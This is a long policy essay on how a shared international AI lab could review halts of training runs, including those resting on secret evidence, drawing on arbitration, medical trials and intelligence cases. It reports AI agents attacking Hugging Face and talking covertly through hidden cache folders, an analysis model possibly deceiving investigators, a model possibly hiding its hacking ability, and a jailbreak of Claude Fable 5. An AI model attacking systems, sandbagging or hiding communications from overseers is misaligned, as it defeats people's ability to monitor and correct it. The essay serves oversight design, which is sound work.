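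| UN veto debate | Nobody | Nothing |

Someone with the power to reject a stated reason seems necessary, but Batson shows that this power is not enough if using it means calling someone a liar. A shared lab can avoid this problem if members voting on a halt decide only whether the evidence meets the treaty's standard, and leave motive to the audit. If the evidence falls short, the halt ends without anyone accusing the halting member of anything.

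Written reasons are easier to test when they make specific claims. The lab can check "the model solves 38% of the hacking tasks, down from 61%" in an afternoon, but no test could disprove "we have serious concerns about this run". However, early evidence is often wrong, so honest members risk embarrassment when they make specific claims. Auditors should therefore penalise a statement only if the member knew it was false when making it. Otherwise members would learn to write vaguely, and their reasons would become boilerplate.

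Consistency is harder to use as a test for pretext in halts than in jury selection, because a member of a shared lab may order one halt in several years, while the prosecutor in Flowers left a record of 42 decisions. Auditors could look at the form's entry on the member's record at home and at how the member voted on other members' halts. A government can also change its mind honestly, after an election or a frightening incident, so an inconsistency should require it to explain but should not count as proof of pretext.

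Publishing reasons did little by itself at the UN, but it preserves claims for later comparison. The most damaging evidence in Foster was in private notes, so the treaty should also require a halting member to keep its internal papers on the halt and show them to the auditors. The other members need the justification at once, but wider publication could wait until the halt ends, because a government that has told its voters a model is dangerous will find it harder to withdraw the halt when its scientists find a fault in the scoring.

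## Independent technical review: standing or ad hoc panels

Members voting on a halt must judge whether the evidence meets the treaty's standard, but most governments lack staff who can check a claim about a model's behaviour within days. A technical panel can check such claims for them, as long as it starts quickly and members ask it a question it can answer.

### A question with a quick answer

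No panel could determine in a week whether the run is safe, which is what the members will most want to know. To be 95% confident that a model does some dangerous thing less than once in 10,000 attempts, testers need about 30,000 attempts in which it never happens. That result covers only one danger, and it is weak evidence if the model can recognise a test.

A panel can find out much faster whether the stated concern is plausible and untested. It would check that the logs support the member's claim, that the feared danger could produce such a result, and that the lab has not already run a test that would have exposed it. In run 12, the earlier example where a model's hacking score fell from 61% to 38%, experts could confirm the drop within hours. A model hiding its ability would score like that, and on day 3 nobody had yet tried the old scoring software or the worked solutions. The panel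 would therefore find the concern plausible and untested, even though a scoring fault was still possible.

Sports arbitrators took a similar approach at the 2026 Winter Olympics. The International Skating Union had provisionally suspended a coach over allegations of abuse. He denied them and appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS). According to Hall & Wilcox's *Milano Cortina 2026 Winter Olympics*, the arbitrators asked whether the suspension had enough initial evidence behind it, served a legitimate aim and was proportionate, not whether he had committed the abuse. They heard the case two days after he filed it and upheld the suspension.

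The panel may approve a halt that a member called in bad faith. If a lab runs 200 independent tests on each saved version of a model, and each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm, there is an 87% chance of at least one false alarm. A member looking for a pretext will therefore usually find an alarming result that nobody has investigated. The panel should ask how many results the member looked through before it found the one it cited. It should also name the test that would settle the concern and estimate how long it would take. If the panel names a two-day test on day 5 and the test finds nothing, the halt can end on day 7 instead of day 14.

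### Choosing the experts

CAS opens a temporary office, called an ad hoc division, at each Olympic Games. Under the rules in CAS's *Ad Hoc Division*, CAS publishes a list of arbitrators before the Games, and they must be present and available at any time. The division's president, rather than the parties, picks three of them, or just one, for each case. The division for the 2026 football World Cup worked the same way with a 48-hour limit, according to Daily Jus' *Justice in 48 Hours* (2026). Despite the name, these divisions are closer to standing panels, because the arbitrators and the procedure are in place before any dispute begins.

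A shared lab could copy this with a list of perhaps 15 experts, from which a president picks three for each halt. Members would approve the list before anyone knew whose halt the experts would judge. Picking the panel would give the president a lot of influence over the outcome, so it may be safer to choose the three by lot from the experts who know the relevant kind of danger.

Choosing experts from scratch can take months. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025 but did not appoint its 40 members until February 2026, with the US voting against. Agreeing on three people would be quicker than agreeing on 40, though perhaps not while the lab's members were arguing about a stopped run. The UN panel could not review a halt itself, since it summarises research in an annual report and has no right to inspect a company's models.

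Companies have also agreed to use a panel without settling how it would work. In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that independent experts would verify any claim by OpenAI to have built AGI. The experts' decision would have affected payments and rights between the two companies, but the announcement did not say who would choose the experts or what test they would apply. In April 2026 the companies revised their deal so that OpenAI's payments no longer depended on its technical progress, which left such a panel much less to decide.

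### Conflicts of interest

CAS arbitrators must disclose anything that could compromise their independence. A party can challenge an arbitrator as soon as it learns of a problem, and the president decides at once. Arbitrators also may not act as lawyers before the division.

These rules would be harder to apply in AI. Many people who understand frontier training have worked for an AI company or own shares in one, and others depend on government grants. If the lab excluded all of them, it might have no competent reviewers left. It could instead exclude only citizens of the halting member, anyone with a current financial interest in a competitor, and anyone who helped to design the run. The lab should resolve objections to reviewers within hours and leave any deeper inquiry to the audit. When the American gymnast Jordan Chiles challenged the independence of an arbitrator who had ruled against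 her in August 2024, the Swiss courts took until January 2026 to reject the challenge.

Experts can also depend on the organisation they are reviewing. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated OpenAI's July 2026 incident with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) discloses that METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free computing credits. It also discloses that the investigators worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. A panel with a treaty right of access would not need the lab's goodwill to be let in again.

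### What the investigators needed from OpenAI

METR investigated an incident in which AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The investigation is the best available guide to how long a technical review of an AI incident takes.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Days since disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident | 0 |
| 29 July | METR and OpenAI agree on terms, and the first visit begins | 8 |
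| 5–6 August | Second visit, to clear up questions from a first report | 15–16 |
| 15–16 August | Third visit, with a much larger set of records | 25–26 |
| 26 August | Publication | 36 |

The three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI. Under the staged lapse rule described earlier, an ad hoc panel on this timetable would have started work on day 8 of a halt, a day after the first vote, and its first report might have missed the day 14 vote as well. If the terms had been settled in advance, the same people could have written that report within about a week.

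Other things made the work faster than it might be in a dispute. METR had already published a list of questions for such investigations, and six of the seven questions it answered resembled ones on the list, while OpenAI asked for the seventh. METR also describes OpenAI's staff as forthcoming, and nine of them spoke to the investigators at some length. Managers who wanted a run to restart might be less helpful.

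The investigators' view of the incident changed with the records they had. For the first two visits, they worked from about 285 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected using keywords linked to the attack. On the third visit, they received 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. They learned only then that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a project stage, was an agent's name. A shared lab's panel should therefore pick its own records and be free to correct its initial findings.

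There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that they sometimes took a while to notice. The same model accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that its analysis often adopted the point of view of the agents under review, and METR could not rule out that the model had been deceptive. A panel reviewing a halt should use a model from a different developer where security permits, or at least one unrelated to the model in training.

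The investigators also could not run the main model behind the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. A halt keeps the saved versions intact, so a treaty can let the panel run them in isolation. Perez recommends giving independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence a stop depends on. He also reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in September 2026 that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day. Evaluators who already had accounts and knew the logs could start reviewing a halt within the hour.

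The investigation had good access, but its terms excluded the broadest questions: whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. The members of a shared lab would want answers to all three before calling a run safe.

### Deadlines on paper and in practice

CAS arbitrators have 24 hours from filing to decide a case, although the president can extend this in exceptional circumstances. They often take longer. CAS (2016) lists how long cases at the Rio Olympics lasted. The first ten on the list took between 26 and 150 hours, with a median of about 82, and four of them ended in withdrawal. The hearings listed took place before the Games opened, so the arbitrators may have taken longer because they had the time.

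British construction law sets a longer limit. Since 1998, either party to most building contracts has been able to refer a dispute to an adjudicator, who has 28 days to decide it. The party that made the referral can allow another 14 days, and any further extension needs both parties' consent. Nazzini and Godhe (2024), in *2024 Construction Adjudication in the United Kingdom*, surveyed 166 people involved in these cases. Only 16% said 28 days was typical, while 48% said 29 to 42 days and 32% said longer. The most common reason for a long case was complexity, but 24% blamed the behaviour of the parties.

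| Procedure | Time limit | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| CAS, Rio 2016 (first ten entries) | 24 hours | 26 to 150 hours |
| CAS, Winter Olympics 2026 | 24 hours | 1 to 2 days for two awards without a hearing; 2 to 4 days just to reach a hearing in three other cases |
| UK construction adjudication | 28 days | Most often 29 to 42 days |
| METR's investigation | None | 28 days from agreement to publication |

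Two arbitration awards at the 2026 Winter Olympics took only a day or two, and both answered a narrow question. A Russian skier and the Irish luge federation had each challenged a decision about who could compete. A single arbitrator rejected each case because the dispute had begun before the arbitration division's period of authority, so neither arbitrator had to decide who was right about eligibility. But applicants lost all nine cases at those Games. Four failed for lack of jurisdiction, and in most of the others the arbitrators gave sports bodies a lot of discretion. A panel that asks only whether a concern is plausible would likewise approve most halts.

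Speed can also produce a wrong result. In the Paris 2024 floor final, Chiles won bronze after her coach successfully disputed her score. Five days later, CAS took the medal away because it found that the coach had complained four seconds after the one-minute deadline. A recording that emerged later suggested that the complaint might have been in time. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court's *Awarding of the bronze medal in the women's artistic gymnastics floor exercise* (2026) describes how the court partly overturned CAS's ruling and sent the case back, more than 17 months after the final. Homburger, the law firm that represented Chiles, counts this as only the sixth time that the court has reopened an arbitration in this way. A shared lab should make reopening much easier, because a panel that rules within days will often lack records that turn up later.

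For a halt, the panel could give its first answer on day 5, two days after the halting member files its detailed statement and two days before the first vote. That is slower than the CAS limit but much faster than construction adjudication. This schedule is realistic only if the panel starts collecting records when the halt begins.

### Stopping rules in medical trials

A standard of evidence is easier to agree on before anyone has seen the evidence. Medical researchers set the standard in advance with monitoring boards, groups of outside experts who see a trial's results while it is still running. The doctors and patients usually do not know who is getting the drug. The board recommends whether to continue, and the trial's sponsor decides.

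One trial in the Women's Health Initiative, a large American study, gave 16,608 women either a placebo or a combination of the hormones oestrogen and progestin. The trial's board reviewed the results every six months. The researchers had decided in advance to require less evidence to stop the trial because of breast cancer than to stop it because the hormones were working. Over the whole trial, they accepted a 5% risk of a false alarm about breast cancer but only a 2.5% risk of wrongly finding a benefit.

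On 31 May 2002 the breast cancer results crossed the limit. According to the investigators' report in the medical journal JAMA, the test statistic was −3.19 and the limit was −2.32. A single test with the same 5% risk of a false alarm would have needed only about −1.64. The limit was stricter because a board that looks every six months has more chances to mistake luck for a real effect. The rule also required an index combining the main harms and benefits to point towards harm, and it did. The board recommended stopping the trial about three years early, and the women stopped taking the pills in July. The extra risk was about eight cases of breast cancer a year for every 10,000 women.

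The board also answered a narrow question, whether the trial had crossed its limit. The board could see that the trial had, even though doctors still disagree about what the result means for younger women.

A shared lab could set similar limits for the few dangers it knows how to measure, and a panel would then only need to confirm that a result was genuine. The lab could also copy the trial's lower bar for harm, since a needless week of halt usually does less harm than a missed danger. But a training run has nothing comparable to the trial's placebo group, because nobody can train the same model twice at full scale to see which behaviour is normal. For dangers without an agreed measure, the panel would have to judge instead whether the concern is plausible and untested.

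### Whether the answer binds

A British adjudicator's decision binds both sides until a court, an arbitrator or a settlement replaces it. The loser normally has to pay before arguing further. David Waksman, the judge in charge of the court that hears challenges, writes in his foreword to Nazzini and Godhe's survey that parties contest only a small proportion of decisions and that the court fully enforces the vast majority of the contested ones.

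Large international building projects often use dispute boards, which are usually standing panels of one or three experts. Fenwick Elliott's *The Effectiveness of Dispute Boards* (2025) dates the first formal one to 1975. Under the 2017 standard contracts of FIDIC, the international federation of consulting engineers, the parties appoint the board at the start and it visits the site every few months. The board still has 84 days to decide a dispute, three times as long as a British adjudicator who has never seen the site. A standing panel is therefore fast only if its rules require speed. Macedo Moreira, in *Dispute Boards in International Construction Law*, finds that sets of rules agree on independence and early appointment but differ on enforcement. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, parties routinely delete dispute boards from standard contracts, and some people regard them as a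 delay because the loser can start again in arbitration.

A binding answer can also discourage people from asking. The WTO's subsidies agreement, in force since 1995, set up a Permanent Group of Experts with five independent members. If a panel hearing a trade dispute asks the group whether a measure is a prohibited subsidy, it must accept the answer without changing it. No panel is known to have asked. One likely reason is that asking would hand the central decision to someone else, and panels can already interpret the agreement themselves. A shared lab should send every halt to its expert panel automatically, rather than let members choose whether to consult it, and the expert panel should drop the case if the member withdraws the halt.

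A yes from the panel could be binding for a short time. It could replace the two supporters that a halting member needs by day 7 under the staged lapse rule, and keep the run stopped until the named test found no problem, or until day 14 at the latest. Any further extension would still need five votes. This would protect a member who has no allies or faces a majority that wants to race. It would also help a member with a clever pretext, who had only a 50% chance of finding two supporters in the earlier example, but a 14-day halt would still be too short for that member to benefit in the earlier model.

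A no from the panel should not end the halt by itself. The other members would see the panel's reasons before voting, and the halting member could still try to persuade two of them that the panel had missed something.

### Late answers and split panels

In 2005, Scotland's Court of Session ruled that a construction adjudicator who had missed the deadline without an extension no longer had the power to decide. The winning party lost its decision because the adjudicator was late. FIDIC's rules are less harsh and let either side move to the next stage if the board is late.

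A shared lab should hold its vote on day 7 even if the panel has not finished. If a late answer automatically prolonged the halt, a member that wanted delay could stall the panel by sending it thousands of pages to read, and managers who wanted to restart could do the same if a late answer ended the halt. By day 7, the panel should give the members its findings so far and a list of the checks it has not completed. The only exception is the earlier rule that postpones the deadlines when managers withhold access.

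A panel of three cannot tie on a yes-or-no question unless someone abstains. It could easily produce three different estimates of the probability of a disaster, which is another reason not to ask for an estimate. CAS lets the panel's president decide alone if there is no majority. The president of a technical panel could do the same, but any dissent should also go to the members, because it can contain useful information, such as an expert's concern that the logs look incomplete.

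CAS arbitrators can also decide part of a case and send the rest to a slower procedure, with temporary measures in force until then. A technical panel could similarly report on day 5 that the drop in a model's score was real and leave its cause to the full investigation.

### Standing and ad hoc panels compared

| | Standing panel | Ad hoc panel |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first answer | Days, if access and terms are ready | Probably two weeks or more |
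| Independence | Members choose experts before they know the case | Members choose experts when they know what each is likely to say |
| Expertise | Can become outdated | Can fit the case |
| Cost | Paid every year, even without a halt | Paid only when needed, but the lab may sit idle while it forms |
| Capture | Experts may grow close to the lab | Experts may want the lab to hire them again |

A standing panel costs little compared with waiting. Suppose five full-time experts and their support cost $5 million a year, half of one day's idle cost in the earlier model. If having them ready saved the eight days that METR and OpenAI needed to agree on terms, it would save $80 million, enough to pay for the panel for 16 years. That saving requires that the halt would otherwise have lasted those extra days, as it might with a false alarm that nobody could explain. Computing for the review adds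 little, since METR's $400,000 of credits is about the cost of idling the cluster for an hour.

Outdated expertise is a more serious weakness. The OpenAI agents communicated by creating folders in the cache of a tool for installing software, and a panel appointed three years earlier might have had nobody who knew where to look. CAS arbitrators can appoint an expert for a single case, and METR similarly brought in a Redwood researcher. A small standing panel could call in one or two specialists from a list of people who had already passed security checks. The specialists would advise but not vote, so nobody could change the outcome by choosing a friendly specialist.

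Capture is harder to prevent, because experts who work beside the lab's staff for years may come to share their confidence in the run. Limiting experts to a single term of three or four years would help, as would barring them from jobs at the lab for some time afterwards. The members should also fund the panel in advance, so that neither the lab's managers nor an angry government can cut off its money during a halt. Auditors could occasionally give the panel an old case whose cause they already know, without telling the experts that it is a test, to see whether the panel still confirms a real danger.

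## Halts that rest on classified or hazardous evidence

A technical panel can check a claim within days only if it can see the evidence, and a halting member will sometimes have good reason to withhold it. The evidence may reveal an intelligence source, such as a tapped phone line that its owner would stop using after discovering the tap. It may give anyone who reads it a way to cause harm, such as a method for getting a model to write computer viruses. Or it may expose the member's own weakness, such as a power grid that runs on software the model has learned to break into.

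Each reason for secrecy calls for different readers. A member protecting a source wants as few readers as possible. Hazardous evidence has to reach the lab's engineers so they can fix the fault. A member hiding its own weakness mostly fears the other members, so it needs a reader who will not report to any government. The secrets also last for different lengths of time. A member can describe a flaw in its power grid once engineers have repaired it, but may need to protect a source for decades.

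### An exception that nobody reviews

If a treaty let members withhold evidence just by calling it secret, the risk justification would be nearly blank. The technical panel would have nothing to test, and the other members would vote without facts. Nobody could apply the re-issue bar, because nobody could tell whether a second halt rested on the same evidence as the first. Auditors could not find abuse, so a member would not risk a fine. In the earlier decision model, a member's expected result from a 7-day pretextual halt would change from a loss of $16.8 million to a gain of $13.2 million.

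If secrecy exempted evidence from review, every member halting a run on a pretext would claim it, much as states can invoke security clauses in trade treaties when they judge for themselves whether the clauses apply. Other members would soon stop believing those with real secrets. But banning secret evidence would cause missed halts, because a member would have to choose between stopping a dangerous run and protecting its source. A treaty can avoid both problems by always requiring review of the evidence but letting secrecy limit who reviews it.

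### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against hacking, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of organisations for cyber-defence. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a jailbreak, a way round Fable's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. The officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

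The next day, the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, and gave it 90 minutes. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 pm. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model, inside or outside the US. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by 10 pm it had switched off both models for everyone.

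Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the government had provided only verbal evidence. Anthropic had seen a demonstration in which Fable found a few minor, known software flaws, and it said other public models could find them too. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop all new frontier models from reaching users. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent legal process grounded in technical facts.

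A senior government official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* said that Anthropic had not taken seriously enough the request to fix the problem. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused, and that officials gave no details in their first call and only demanded that it take Fable down.

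The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of the stronger version. Anthropic later repeated the work in Amazon's report. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws and that every model Anthropic tested could write the one demonstration attack in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but anyone with Amazon's report and access to those models could check it.

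On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls. Anthropic restored access to both models on 1 July, with a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands, but according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, it was not immediately clear what had changed officials' minds.

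### Several possible motives

The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that officials also suspected a group linked to China had got into Mythos. Anthropic says the officials never raised this during the talks about the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking and eavesdropping agency, had been pressing for emergency controls before Fable came out.

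Others suspected retaliation. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had tried to bar the Pentagon from using its models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the government then labelled the company a supply chain risk. Sacks denied any connection. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government had not published the order or its reasons, and that it could end the speculation by explaining the threat.

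Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. He also said that it had not been reviewed by other agencies, which the law did not require, as S&P Global (2026) reported. Without seeing that evaluation, outsiders cannot tell whether danger, distrust or retaliation led to the order. A judge saw the government's file on the earlier supply chain label and called it "slim" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Only a reviewer with access to the file could make that judgment, though it is not evidence about the June order.

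Auditors could also use the breadth of the order as a clue. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that foreign military intelligence services would get the models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The law firm calls it unprecedented to use this ground against every foreign person in every country. An order much wider than the stated danger may point to a hidden motive. But a frightened government may also issue the widest order it can, and the government acted a day after Jassy's warning.

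### From a released model to a training run

The June order stopped people from using a finished model but left Anthropic free to train new ones. Customers lost a service overnight, which would not happen in a training halt. Outsiders could also compare Fable with other public models, whereas only people inside a shared lab can test a model in training. The order had no end date and no scheduled vote, so Anthropic had to negotiate.

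Some of the same problems would probably recur in a halt. An order aimed at some users became a total shutdown because the company could not separate them from the rest. Similarly, a member that objected only to a run's hacking exercises might stop the whole run if the lab could not remove those exercises. The people who had to repair the fault also needed the evidence. Anthropic built its filter while reviewing Amazon's report with Amazon and the government, and it could hardly have blocked the technique without a description of it.

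### The pause in code-breaking research

Reports in December 2026 described a stop based on hazardous evidence. Unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic had helped researchers find weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, and a full description of such a weakness could show an attacker where to start. The NSA asked both companies to pause this research and limit any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency, according to a New York Times story relayed by Faisal (2026) in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*.

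The requests predated the press reports about them. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story based on unnamed sources, dates Anthropic's pause to October and a similar pause at Google to November. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that one fear was that China could steal the work, and that it was unclear whether all the companies had complied.

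On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic issued a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) confirming that they had found weaknesses, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. The companies announced no pause, and they endorsed the view that slowing legitimate research will not keep adversaries from making similar discoveries.

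In June the government and the company argued about the facts. This time the companies had made the discoveries themselves, so they knew what worried the government, but the public could check nothing. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of mixed messages that left even security experts struggling to judge the threat, while Bitcoin plunged. A shared lab should agree in advance on a short public statement for secret halts, so that nine governments do not each brief the press.

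The NSA may also have had mixed motives. According to the Reuters story, the agency is considering a rule that would give it a first look at any significant code-breaking discovery. That could help the NSA protect the public, but also read other countries' messages. If a shared lab's model found a weakness in encryption that all nine members used, a member with a strong code-breaking agency might call a halt to keep the details from the other eight. A halt over hazardous evidence should therefore restrict the findings to reviewers and the engineers working on a fix, locking out even the member that called it.

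### A theft that only one member has seen

Suppose a member's intelligence service taps a foreign agency and intercepts part of a file that appears to contain the weights of the shared lab's model. According to messages sent with the file, a new copy arrives every week. The member orders a halt. If it explains why, the thief may find out about the tap, especially if the thief works at the lab.

A halt keeps the thief from getting a more capable version next week, but the thief can still copy the versions already saved. The member's day 3 statement would have to explain why the lab should not just change its access keys and keep training. One good answer is that nobody knows who is copying the files, so the lab might give the new keys to the thief.

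### Closed hearings

The simplest procedure is to show the intercept to reviewers with security clearance. Five of the nine founders in the Forethought plan already share intelligence, so one of them could show it to the other four and win a 5-of-9 vote while the remaining members voted without seeing it. South Korea or Germany would have no such group to share it with. The lab therefore needs a few reviewers whom every member has cleared in advance, and some could come from the standing technical panel.

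Reviewers who hear only the halting member's side may miss an innocent explanation. British courts deal with this by appointing special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who represent the excluded party in closed hearings. Once they have read the secret evidence, they generally cannot discuss the case with that party without permission.

In A and Others v. United Kingdom (2009), the European Court of Human Rights considered the cases of foreign terrorism suspects whom Britain had detained without trial, partly on secret evidence. The Court held that a special advocate can make up for the secrecy only if the suspect knows enough about the allegations to give useful instructions. British lawyers call this minimum disclosure the gist. One man knew that the government had evidence of large sums moving through his bank account, but he won on this point because he did not know what connected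 the money to terrorism. Others lost because the government had told them about specific meetings, with dates and places.

In a shared lab, the special advocate would argue for the members and managers who want to resume training. Suppose the intercepted file was a set of fake weights that the lab's security team had planted to catch thieves. The advocate would not know to ask about this unless the managers had received a gist such as "someone outside the lab has been receiving copies of this run's weights since early March". This gist leaves out the tap and the foreign agency, but it could still alert a thief on the staff, so the lab should first secure its logs and then tell only a few managers.

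### An ombudsperson, and evidence nobody may see

The United Nations put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its al-Qaeda sanctions list in 2001, and the EU froze his assets. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in his favour in 2013 (Kadi II). It held that judges may examine evidence that the sanctioned person cannot see, but must consider how far to trust it given that he could not respond to it. If the authorities withhold evidence from the judges too, the judges must decide the case using only what they have been shown. The court found that one of the allegations against Kadi was too vague and that the EU had no evidence for the others, because the UN had sent it only a summary of reasons.

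The UN had by then set up its own review. Since 2010 an ombudsperson has examined requests from people who want to be taken off the al-Qaeda list. The ombudsperson can't compel governments to show secret files and relies on voluntary arrangements with them. But under a 2011 rule, a recommendation to remove someone takes effect after 60 days unless every member of the sanctions committee votes to keep the person on the list, or one member refers the case to the Security Council. A government that withholds its evidence therefore risks seeing the person removed. The committee removed Kadi through this process in October 2012.

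An ombudsperson like the UN's could read the intercept in the halting member's capital, so that no copy left the building, and tell the other members only whether it gave a credible basis for suspecting theft. This would also help a member that wanted to hide its own weakness, because no other government would see the file. The UN process is far too slow for a shared lab, since gathering information alone takes four months. The lab's ombudsperson would need clearance from all members beforehand and a deadline of about three days.

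A single ombudsperson is also easier to fool than a panel. A hostile state trying to delay the lab could plant a false file where it knew a member was gathering intelligence, and an honest member would then halt the run on forged evidence. The ombudsperson needs technical help to detect such forgeries.

### Fixing the evidence on the first day

A member that halts a run on a pretext may look for better reasons afterwards. It can prove that it had its evidence at the start, without showing it, by making a cryptographic commitment. The tool for this is a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint. The common SHA-256 function produces 64 characters, and changing a single comma in the file gives a completely different result. The member computes

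c = H(r, E),

where E is the evidence, r is a long random number and H is the hash function. It puts c in its hour 0 notice. When a reviewer later reads E and r, the reviewer computes the fingerprint again and checks that it matches. The random number stops outsiders from guessing the contents, which would otherwise be possible for a short message.

In the theft example, the fingerprint would show that the intercept existed before the halt, but not that it was genuine. A member could also file fingerprints of ten different stories and open only the one that turned out best, so the treaty should allow one fingerprint per halt and make the member open the whole file to a reviewer. Evidence that arrived later could have its own dated fingerprint. OpenAI and Anthropic did not say which encryption they had found weaknesses in, so a cautious lab would also keep a sealed physical copy.

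### Finding the danger again inside the lab

The reviewers may not need the intercept if they can find the theft themselves. The member could ask the technical panel to examine outgoing traffic and the use of storage drives at one site in early March. If a saved version takes up 4 terabytes, sending it out over a week would add about 6.6 megabytes a second to outgoing traffic, which should stand out at a site that normally sends little. If the site has no outside connection, the panel would look for a missing drive.

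A precise request can reveal the source. The panel could hide it among nine other checks, but if the panel found the theft in the place the member had named, the thief might still wonder how it knew where to look. Britain had this problem in the Second World War, when it knew the routes of enemy convoys from decoded messages. It often sent a plane over a convoy before attacking, so that the enemy would think the plane had found it. A lab that ran random security checks every week would have a similar cover story, and might catch some thieves without any tip.

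For hazardous evidence, reproduction is probably the best procedure, because the panel can test the danger in isolation and report only the result. The June case suggests the panel should also run the same test on weaker models that are already public. If those models can do the same harm, halting the new run won't prevent it. Reproduction works less well when the danger is outside the lab. The panel can't reproduce a foreign agency's plans, and a log with no sign of theft may mean only that the thief deleted the records.

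### Comparing two things without seeing either

Nuclear arms inspectors have a similar problem. They want to know that a warhead is real before a country dismantles it and gets credit for disarming, but the country cannot let them see the design. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposed a test that shows whether two warheads match and, ideally, nothing else.

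They explain the idea with marbles. Suppose a host has two cups with 37 marbles each and wants to prove that the numbers are equal without revealing them. The host secretly fills two buckets with 63 marbles each. The inspector chooses which bucket to pour into which cup, then counts 100 marbles in both and learns only that the cups matched. If one cup had held 30 marbles, the host would have needed 70 in one of the buckets. Half the time, the inspector would have poured that bucket into the other cup and counted 107 and 93. A host that cheated in ten rounds would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of escaping detection.

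With warheads, neutrons replace the marbles. They pass through the warhead and leave a pattern of counts on detectors that the host has already loaded with the opposite pattern. If the warhead matches the reference, every detector shows the same total, apart from random noise, so the inspector sees a blank image. The inspector again decides at random which detectors go with which warhead. Glaser and colleagues tested this in computer simulations, and some of them later built a working version that compared arrangements of metal cubes.

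The test needs a reference that the inspector trusts, such as a warhead taken from a missile the inspector picked. An intercepted message has no such reference, so no zero-knowledge method can prove that it is genuine. For the stolen file, the lab's own saves could serve as the reference. The panel could put the member's fragment into an offline computer that compares it with every save and reports only "match" or "no match". The managers would not learn which week's copy the member had intercepted, a detail from which the thief might have worked out where the tap was.

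Managers who wanted to hide a theft might load altered saves. The panel could catch them by also submitting a fragment it had copied during an earlier inspection, with the fragments unlabeled and in random order. If the saves were altered, the panel's own fragment would also fail to match.

A match would prove that weights had left the lab, but not who took them. The halting member's own staff could have copied a fragment to create a pretext for the halt. This would be harder under the Forethought plan, which requires six founders to unlock the weights. Under that plan, a single member's possession of any part of the weights would already be a sign of a security failure.

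| Procedure | What it could establish about the theft | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared reviewers | Whether the intercept looks genuine | They hear one side |
| Special advocate with a gist | Whether there is an innocent explanation | The gist may alert the thief |
| Ombudsperson | Whether suspicion is credible | One person can be fooled |
| Commitment | That the file existed before the halt | The file may be false |
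| Reproduction by a panel | That copying took place | The thief may have deleted the logs |
| Sealed comparison | That the member holds real weights | It does not identify the thief |

### When a member shows nothing to anyone

The procedures can be combined within the first week. The member files its fingerprint at hour 0, the ombudsperson reads the intercept by day 3, and the panel reports on the logs and the fragment by day 5, before the first vote on day 7. A special advocate could then test the case before the vote on day 14.

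Some members will still refuse to show their evidence to anyone, perhaps because a person's life depends on keeping it secret. The rule from Kadi II would apply, and the others would vote on what they had seen. The halt would probably lapse after 7 days. But if refusing carried no penalty, any member who wanted a week's delay could again get one by claiming that the evidence was secret.

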